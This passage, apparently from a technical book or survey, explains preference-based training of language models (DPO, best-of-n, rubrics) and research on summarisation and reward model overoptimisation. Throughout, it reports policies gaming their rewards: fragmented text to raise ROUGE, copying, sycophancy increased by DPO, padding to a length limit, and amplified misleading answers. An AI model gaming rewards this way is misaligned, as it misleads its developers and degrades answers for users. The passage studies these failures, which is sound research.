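where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. The average of R turns out to equal β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first part doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π = π*.

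So the ideal policy is the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's score. Suppose the reference model could write only two summaries of a post, with equal probability, and they score 1.2 and 0.4. The ideal policy writes the higher-scoring summary 69% of the time with β = 1, 83% with β = 0.5, and 99.97% with β = 0.1. Real policies can write too many texts to list, so nobody can compute Z(x) exactly, and sampling directly from π* is impractical.

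Reinforcement learning therefore adds two approximations. The reward model only imitates the raters, and the trained policy only approaches π*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* separated the two by replacing the human raters with a program that scores the sentiment of reviews. With 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices, training on a reward model worked nearly as well as training on the program's scores. But after 2 million texts the policy still scored clearly lower than the ideal policy would have at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of that gap. In this case the second approximation lowered the score more than the first, but the program was perfectly consistent, unlike human raters.

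### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal policy can be read backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy is thus the ideal policy for some reward, and a developer can calculate that reward from probabilities, except for the unknown Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same input. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the pairwise loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

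loss = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here y_w is the text the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. The comparisons now enter the policy's own loss, without a separate reward model. Training doesn't have to generate anything, since the two texts already exist. The policy's probabilities for them are differentiable, so the original obstacle no longer applies.

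At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and every comparison has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training then makes the preferred summary one and a half times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected summary half as likely. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.11, and the loss has fallen only to 0.64. To reach the difference of 0.8 from the earlier example, the ratio between the two summaries' probabilities would have to change by a factor of e⁸, or nearly 3,000. If each summary has 40 tokens, this only requires making each token of the preferred summary about 10% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

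Each update pushes up the probability of the preferred text and pushes down that of the other, more strongly when the policy's implied scores rank the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The weighted loss still depends only on the gap between the two texts' scores, so it can fall while the preferred text becomes less likely, as long as the other becomes less likely faster. The lost probability must then go to texts that no rater has seen.

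DPO takes much less computation than PPO because the developer trains one model and uses the frozen reference model only to compute probabilities for a fixed set of texts. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO in experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In theory, under mild assumptions, a policy can also represent any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

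With a limited stock of comparisons, the two methods can still produce different results. A reward model scores new texts as the policy changes, though its scores may be wrong. Standard DPO doesn't evaluate new texts from the policy during training. It also works best when the reference model wrote the texts in the comparisons. For comparisons from elsewhere, such as a public dataset, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the preferred texts. Developers can add fresh judgments to DPO only in rounds, by stopping training, having people compare texts from the latest policy, and training again. The advantage of fresh judgments for summaries of Reddit posts suggests that such rounds can be worthwhile, though that experiment used a reward model.

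Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats DPO as the first of a family of methods that take gradient steps directly on preference data. People often call these methods RLHF too, so when a company says it trained a model "with RLHF", readers can no longer tell whether it used a reward model.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n generates n texts independently and uses the reward model to pick one, without training the policy. It needs the same comparisons as reinforcement learning because it uses the same reward model, but a developer can try it as soon as that model exists and switch it off just as easily. New judgments take effect on the next request after the developer updates the reward model with them, whereas a trained policy would have to be trained again. However, every request takes n times as much computation to generate for as long as the system is in use.

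Best-of-n has no optimisation step that can fall short, so the only approximation is the reward model. It is also limited in how far it can go. A text can win only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the reference model. Best-of-16 therefore can't make any text more than 16 times as likely as before. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives upper bounds on the resulting KL divergence, which never exceed

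log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 1.8 nats. Reaching the 10 nats of the cheerful story policy would take at least 60,000 candidates per request, so best-of-n is practical only for modest changes, and larger ones require training. One compromise is to train the policy with cross-entropy on the winning texts, as eBay's researchers did with the well-rated translations, so that it learns to write such texts in one attempt.

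### Current practice

Developers still use these losses, but the judgments that go into them now often come from programs or other models instead of people. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, it can supply the reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes rule-based checks and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to verify. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs check the answers where they can, and a judge model scores the rest. The algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the group's average reward replaces PPO's value model.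 It drops any group whose answers all earn the same reward, because there is nothing to learn from it.

Even the comparisons for DPO may involve no rater. For the Olmo 3 models that reason before answering, the developers gave each of 200,000 prompts to a large model, Qwen3 32B, and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the large model's answer as preferred without anyone reading either. The method relies on the difference between the answers being informative, even if neither is very good. Further cross-entropy training on the large model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but contrasting them with the small model's answers helped. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the DPO stage raised the score on a set of programming problems from 67.8 to 75.1, and on the 2024 questions from a mathematics competition from 69.6 to 74.6. It lowered the score on one test of following instructions from 77.9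 to 75.9, but the reinforcement learning stage then raised it above 77.9.

Manufactured pairs have biases of their own. For the Olmo 3 models that answer directly, the DPO data included 125,000 manufactured pairs, each with one answer from a large model and one from a small model, and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in the DPO stage and stayed high afterwards. Training on the manufactured pairs alone produced more of this agreement than training on the judged pairs alone. No person had chosen between the answers, so the increase did not come directly from human raters' liking for agreement, which is an obvious explanation when a model flatters its users.

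For open-ended writing, which no program can check, developers increasingly use *rubrics*, written lists of criteria that a judge model applies to each text. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company has stopped using reward models trained on many human annotations to output a single number. The policy now judges texts using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. The company, which is assessing its own product, says that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust. An evident weakness is that a model that can't recognise an error in its own writing may well miss it when grading.

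People still write many of the rubrics. *C2* (2026), a paper on training reward models to use them, observes that most come from human annotators or companies' proprietary models, and criticises current methods for largely assuming that the rubrics are correct. An incomplete rubric, like a biased rater, can reward flawed text. If the criteria for a summary omit accuracy, a policy can earn full marks for a summary that contains an invented fact.

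Human comparisons can also train the model that writes the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes a separate rubric for each research question. The model is rewarded when its rubric scores the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Two other rewards, for correct formatting and for quality as rated by a judge model, are not based directly on people's comparisons of reports. The finished rubrics then provide the reward for training a policy to write reports. Human comparisons therefore affect the policy only through the rubric writer and a judge model, either of which can distort them. But a developer can read a rubric and remove a bad criterion, which isn't possible with a bare score.

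A few detailed judgments may also be more useful than many simple ones when the reward model writes out its reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a limited number of human critiques to train such a model's explanations as well as its choices. A model can pick the same text as the rater for a bad reason, which a test of choices alone would miss, so the paper also counts how often a correct choice comes with a critique that shares no more than half of the person's core arguments.

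Developers also use their own impressions, though not as a loss. The Olmo 3 team asked candidate versions a series of informal "vibe-test" questions and used the results to help decide which version to keep. Olmo and DeepSeek both publish their models' parameters, and companies that publish less about their training may still rely more on paid raters.

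## What training on judgments gained and lost in summarisation

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers trained summarisers on ROUGE scores, human ratings and human comparisons, and each time asked people to judge the results. They mostly used two datasets. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with the highlights printed beside them, and TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") pairs Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries.

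### ROUGE as a target

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summariser in three ways. The first version minimised cross-entropy on human-written summaries. The second started from that model and used reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE-L, which rewards a summary for sharing a long sequence of words with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. The third combined both objectives. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers then scored each summary from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had produced it.

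| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest ROUGE scores in the table and the lowest human ratings. One summary from this model, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the Bahrain Grand Prix, opens with two sound sentences, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and ends in single words separated by full stops. It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, while the more readable summaries from the other two versions scored 44 and 42. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

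Adding cross-entropy helped because people rarely write such fragments, so training the model to predict human text as well makes it less likely to produce them. The KL penalty in later work has a similar effect. However, the mixed version scored only about 0.3 points higher than plain cross-entropy on either human scale, and the difference could be partly chance.

### Ratings in place of ROUGE

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) explains why ROUGE made a poor training target despite its fair reputation as a measure. ROUGE ranks summarisation systems reliably when averaged over many documents, but reinforcement learning uses the score of each single summary. The researchers compared ROUGE scores with human ratings for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Five crowdworkers rated each summary. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the average rating was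 between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the ROUGE variant. The researchers counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the best two of the five for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries identified as good by ROUGE met this standard.

Random errors would mainly have slowed training. The fragments in the Button summary come from a systematic error. Words that don't form sentences still received credit, and a policy can learn to earn that credit every time.

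Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on the same ratings, which they converted into pairwise preferences. On summaries outside its training data, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it picked were good. They then took an existing summariser that selects sentences from an article and rephrases them, and trained the selection step on either ROUGE-L or the reward model. Three people rated each version's summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3. The reward-model version averaged 2.20 and the ROUGE version 1.75. The reward-model version was rated higher on 15 articles and lower on three. Two of its summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with six of the ROUGE version's. The test was small, but the difference in ratings was statistically significant. The ROUGE version scored higher on ROUGE-1, 40.9 to 39.2.

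The reward did not affect the rephrasing, which still introduced errors. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promises to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather was late, but the summary attributes the promise to Mayweather.

Böhm and colleagues warn that a good reward is not necessarily a good evaluation metric. A reward for one task has to separate the best summaries from mediocre ones, while a metric must rank summaries at every level of quality and work across different genres and kinds of summary.

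### The copying summarisers

The same month, OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reported that raters preferred its policy's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The policy, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, had never trained on a human-written summary.

The researchers found these win rates worrying. The raters had also preferred *lead-3*, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source, to the human summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. They even preferred lead-3 to the trained policy, though by smaller margins, 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. The policy had also learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. The paper calls such policies "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preamble.

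Copying helped accuracy, because a sentence copied whole from the source usually stays true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. Another policy had trained on human-written summaries before learning from judgments. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but just 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. It paraphrased badly, often swapping names. The raters' instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so raters who preferred the copies were partly following them.

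Raters often chose copied sentences over a person's summary, and their instructions don't account for this. The researchers suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, which is much faster than checking facts. The researchers didn't notice the problem in time, partly because they had to collect judgments quickly while the policy trained. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, a researcher and a rater picked the same one 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 25% by chance. Two researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

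The 96% win rate came from the same pool of raters whose judgments had trained the policy. If they liked copying, they would reward it in training and again in the evaluation, so the win rate could not reveal the problem. The paper calls this kind of evaluation "perilous". The researchers found the problem through other evidence, such as lead-3's win rate and the share of copied sentences.

### Better judgments

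Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tried to get better judgments. They paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing the post, raters had to write down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The work took thousands of hours and produced 64,832 comparisons.

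Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on summaries from one small model, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time both over the whole training set and in the main evaluation. Raters chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%. Correcting for chance with the formula for agreement coefficients turns 73% into 0.46, and the earlier study's 38% and 46% into 0.17 and 0.28. Agreement with the researchers had therefore clearly improved, even if the two sets of summaries were not equally hard to judge.

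The new raters also differed from the old ones in scoring simple copying baselines poorly on Reddit posts. On news articles they still preferred lead-3 to the human summaries, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 143 of these comparisons and read the raters' explanations for the 20 that lead-3 won by at least three points. Thirteen of the 20 human summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written the summaries as highlights for readers who could see the headline, which the dataset omits. Raters in the earlier study may therefore have been right, in some cases, to prefer copied news text to poor reference summaries.

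### What the policies gained

The policies started as models trained with cross-entropy on the Reddit summaries, then learned from a reward model with PPO and a KL penalty. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only with cross-entropy, the figure was 43%. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win half of these matchups, because its summaries would match theirs in quality. Winning well over half requires some information about which summaries are better, and the human comparisons used to train the reward model supplied it.

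The feedback policy with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70% of the time. On a separate scale from 1 to 7, 45% of its summaries got the top score for overall quality, compared with 20% for the cross-entropy model of the same size and 23% for the posters' summaries. The improvement was largest in coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes.

The feedback policies had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more. Stiennon and colleagues expected this and had kept only posts whose human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that lengths would overlap. After controlling for length, the large policy's win rate fell to about 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over the cross-entropy model of the same size. But a reader may well want the extra detail when summaries are limited to 48 tokens.

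The reward model seems to have favoured length more than the raters did. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then measured how often other people and the reward model preferred the improved version. When the edit made a summary longer, both preferred the improved version 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the large reward model did so only about two-thirds of the time.

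Copying was less extensive than it had been earlier. By a measure based on word pairs in the same order, 46% of the large feedback policy's text overlapped with the post, slightly less than the cross-entropy model's 49%. The small policy's overlap rose from 49% to 53%.

The policies also summarised news, although they had trained only on Reddit. The large feedback policy averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 4.41 for the cross-entropy model trained on the same posts. A model of the same size trained on the news summaries themselves got 5.40, and its summaries were about 70% longer. The news scores are better evidence of a general gain than the Reddit win rates, because a policy that only picked up the quirks of Reddit summaries would not have done so well on articles. But lead-3 still beat all of these models.

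### What happened under stronger optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust the reward model by training policies against an earlier version of it, which was trained on about three-quarters as many comparisons. They varied the strength of the KL penalty across policies, and raters compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

The summaries improved under light optimisation. As the penalty weakened further, the reward model predicted ever higher win rates, but the actual win rates levelled off and then fell. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. The most extreme policy was about 250 nats from the reference model, while the final policies, trained against later reward models, were 14 and 18 nats away.

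The reward models seemed to judge ordinary summaries well. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the large reward model preferred the correct version 97% of the time. But they also found errors that a policy could exploit. They added "What should I do?" to human summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters aren't asking for advice, and the small reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about 66% of the time. About two-thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, and many of those ask for advice, so the question was probably a sign of a faithful summary in most of the data. The large reward model usually preferred the version without the question, but it chose a post's title over the same title written twice only 58% of the time.

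The final reward models were also trained on summaries from the optimised policies, including more than 8,000 new comparisons between two summaries from the same optimised policy. This should have made the reward models more reliable on such summaries, though the published curve of quality rising and then falling comes from the earlier reward model. Later work fitted formulas to such curves.

### ROUGE and the reward model compared

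Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE in both roles. To assess it as a measure, they took pairs of summaries by the same model and counted how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the one a rater preferred. They did the same for the reward model, summary length and a second rater. The table gives the results for two models with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Agreement with a rater | Summaries from the cross-entropy model | Summaries from the feedback policy |
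|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Large reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Length (longer is better) | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

ROUGE went from slightly better than chance at predicting raters' preferences to no better than chance on the feedback policy's summaries. Part of the decline may reflect harder comparisons, since raters also agreed less with one another about these summaries, though their agreement was still about ten points above chance, with a standard error of six points. Choosing the longer summary would have predicted their preferences better than ROUGE did. On Reddit, the feedback policies' average ROUGE scores were slightly below those of the cross-entropy models, so a researcher relying only on ROUGE would have concluded that the training had done harm.

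To compare ROUGE and the reward models as targets, the researchers used best-of-n. They sampled n summaries of a post, up to 2,048, from the small cross-entropy model, picked the best by ROUGE or by one of three reward models, and had people judge the picks. Selecting by ROUGE is possible only in an experiment, because computing the score requires a human summary of the same post. As n grew, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower win rate, because ROUGE was a worse predictor of which of a model's ordinary summaries people would like. Broken text of the kind Paulus and colleagues got from reinforcement learning can't explain the result, since best-of-n doesn't change the model.

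### What the experiments leave open

Some of the gap between 61% and 43% may come from better data rather than from a better loss. The cross-entropy models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and without pay, while the feedback policies also learned from thousands of hours of work by paid, supervised raters. The comparison therefore doesn't show that money is better spent on judgments than on examples. For a fair test, the same raters would have had to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries to train a cross-entropy model. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it would have cost too much. Reinforcement learning for the larger policy also took about 320 GPU-days.

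The researchers also trained and evaluated the policies by the same standard of quality. They defined a good summary, taught the raters to apply that definition, and used the raters' judgments for both purposes. They excluded from the evaluation the 1,913 posts they had used to choose between models, and they kept checking the raters' judgments against their own, which protects against the failure of the copying summarisers. Neither precaution shows whether readers with a different idea of a good summary would prefer the same policy.

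All of this work concerns short English summaries by models that are tiny by current standards. The win rates are measured against summaries written by Reddit users, which any current chatbot would probably beat more often, so they are little help in estimating what feedback would add to a newer model. Summarisation is also a favourable case for human judgment, because a rater can check every claim in a summary against a short post in a minute or two, which isn't possible for a long research report.

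The basic result has held up outside OpenAI. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a close reproduction of the Reddit experiments with Pythia, a family of openly available models, and shows how the results of PPO scale with model size. The gains therefore probably didn't depend on anything peculiar to OpenAI's models or code. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarisation, which suggests that the gains didn't depend on reinforcement learning either. Neither result shows whether spending the same money on good examples would have worked better.

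## Choosing how hard to optimise

A developer who trains a policy on human judgments has to decide when to stop. The developer cannot rely on the reward model's score, because it can keep rising after the texts start to get worse, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments.

### How training enlarges an error

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are misleading. Their true value is −1, but they sound convincing, so their proxy score is +1. The other 90% score 0 on both scales. An evaluator who averages the proxy scores reports +0.1, when the true average is −0.1. The reported average is 0.2 too high, but reporting it does not change the model's answers.

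Now suppose a developer trains on the same scores. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, so the share of misleading answers becomes

0.1 e^(1/β) / (0.1 e^(1/β) + 0.9)

The share of misleading answers is 45% at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.2. The average proxy score rises to +0.45 and +0.94, while the true average falls to −0.45 and −0.94. Best-of-16 selection has a similar effect. It returns a misleading answer whenever one is among the 16 candidates, which happens 81% of the time. Staying close to the reference model gives little protection, because misleading answers were already common in its output. The policy with β = 0.2 is only about 2 nats away from it.

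Training can usually find good answers as well as misleading ones. Suppose instead that half of the answers are ordinary, with a true value and a proxy score of 0, 49% are good and score +1 on both, and 1% are misleading, with a true value of −1 and a proxy score of +2. The table shows the ideal policy for several values of β.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Average true value | Misleading answers |
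|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1% |
| β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 4% |
| β = 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 6% |
| β = 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.66 | 12% |
| β = 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 36% |
| β = 0.2 | 1.75 | −0.50 | 75% |

This proxy measures the reference model very accurately, with an error of 0.03. Training on it helps at first, because good answers are far more common than misleading ones. As β shrinks, the extra point that misleading answers score has a greater effect, until they replace the good ones.

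*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases a general hypothesis on the same two factors. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can get the same score. Training then amplifies whichever high-scoring texts are easiest to produce.

### Two laws for the rise and fall

Tracing such a curve with human raters would take a huge number of judgments, since each point needs its own win rate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, and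 optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each. They then scored the policy's answers with the gold model, on a scale where the original policy averages 0 and the scores have a variance of 1.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

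Here α and β are coefficients that the researchers fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the gain fades. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The peak is therefore at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance.

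If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, values chosen only for illustration, the score peaks at 0.8, where d = 2 and the divergence is 4 nats. Reaching 4 nats takes about 150 candidates by the earlier formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000, the divergence is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats and the score falls to 0.76. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 0.90, where d = 4.5 and the divergence is 20 nats.

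The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then tested it at n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and it predicted the new scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the earlier results, which any flexible enough formula can achieve.

Individual questions follow the curve less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten candidates. From 100, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole that the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

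The KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning required a far larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, partly because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality. The two methods gave much more similar results when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

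### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks, and the fitted coefficients changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on new comparisons. A reward model trained for one pass on 2,000 comparisons got 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons got 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 got 0.655. The threshold probably depends on the task, and these labels had no noise, so a developer with inconsistent raters may need more comparisons.

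Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy faster. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that a model able to manipulate its reward model deliberately might not follow these laws at all.

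### Why noise alone can't cause a fall

The simplest of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms, selection for the error in a score, is called *regressional Goodhart*. If quality X and noise Z are independent and both normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected quality of a text with proxy score s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose quality and noise vary equally. A text that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5, and a text that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality is only half the score, but it still rises as the score rises. This kind of error therefore can't make expected quality fall, however hard the developer optimises.

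A fall therefore needs a different kind of error. Noise with rare but enormous values could cause one, since the proof assumes noise that is normal or very small. Errors that depend on the text could also cause one. In the table above, the proxy scores ordinary and good answers correctly but overrates misleading ones by three points, so strong optimisation concentrates on the texts with the largest errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which the policy moves to texts unlike those that the reward model learned from, and they associate it with β. The example shows that a fall doesn't require unfamiliar texts, because the reference model already wrote the misleading answers.

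The distinction affects what fresh judgments can do. Suppose a developer splits a training run into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and collects new comparisons for the reward model before each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning formula gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the illustrative coefficients, using two rounds instead of one raises the score at 20 nats from 0.90 to about 1.5. The researchers did not test this calculation, and the gain can't continue forever as k grows. New rounds don't help with regressional Goodhart because they leave α unchanged. To reduce it, the developer needs less noisy judgments or a reward model that learns more from them.

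The two effects may not separate so cleanly in practice. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected to this interpretation of the coefficients. Gao, posting as leogao, replied that some regressional Goodhart can be isolated but the rest is "a bit blurry".

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The reinforcement-learning curves come from runs without a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold score at a given divergence from the original policy hardly changed. A penalised run levelled off at some divergence, with about the same gold score as an unpenalised run had when it passed that point, so the penalty acted like early stopping in this experiment. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

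The finding that penalised and early-stopped policies score alike is less certain than the scaling laws. It rests on curves that overlap on a plot, and leogao says it is sensitive to other training settings. He also had no data on whether the policies resemble each other in other ways. PPO also limits each update, so even the runs without a penalty were restrained.

Many developers still rely on the penalty. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls it the main lever against overoptimisation. With a penalty, a run can settle down without anyone watching it, but the policy is only protected if the penalty is strong enough for the reward in question. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a penalty of 0.02. Their reward was a formula they devised themselves, based on citations, legal jargon and length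 rather than human judgments. The average reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. Nearly all of the fall came from responses without a proper answer, because the model had learned to write until it hit the length limit and left no room for the line that should have contained "yes" or "no".

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns reward in ways the developer would not endorse. In a direct comparison, stopping training on the detector's signal produced a better Llama 2 7B model than using an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. GPT-4 was the judge, so the comparison would miss any fault that GPT-4 overlooks.

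### What a synthetic judge leaves out

In these experiments, the gold model is right by definition. Gao lists three gaps in real RLHF: a reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar texts, it doesn't fit its training data perfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want. The experiments include the first two gaps but not the third. If raters prefer misleading answers because they sound convincing, a gold model trained on their judgments will score those answers higher too. The gold score will then rise where the true value falls, and the turning point on the curve will come too late or not at all. Gao suspects that this third gap could account for most of the difficulty.

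The gold model and its proxies also have the same architecture and both come from the GPT-3 family, so they may make some of the same mistakes. This would make the proxies look more reliable than they would if people judged them. The gold model is also perfectly consistent, unlike any group of human raters. A developer therefore can't use the published curves to set a safe divergence in nats. The shape of the curve has better support, because Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human raters.

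Overoptimisation also differs from *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert points out that an overoptimised policy does earn higher proxy scores, even on prompts outside its training data. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also leads to over-optimisation, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference between implied scores. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint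 with each method, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak constraints, the policies often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model drifted furthest, and its win rate fell almost immediately. The largest model's win rate hardly fell under IPO, whose loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected texts. DPO's loss keeps falling as that gap widens.

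The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a parabola in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula. The results support a rise and fall in win rate more strongly than they support any particular equation.

The cause seems to be that the loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to answers nobody has judged. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged answer C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy does too. A policy that writes A and B half the time each meets this condition, but so does one that nearly always writes C and writes A and B equally rarely. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

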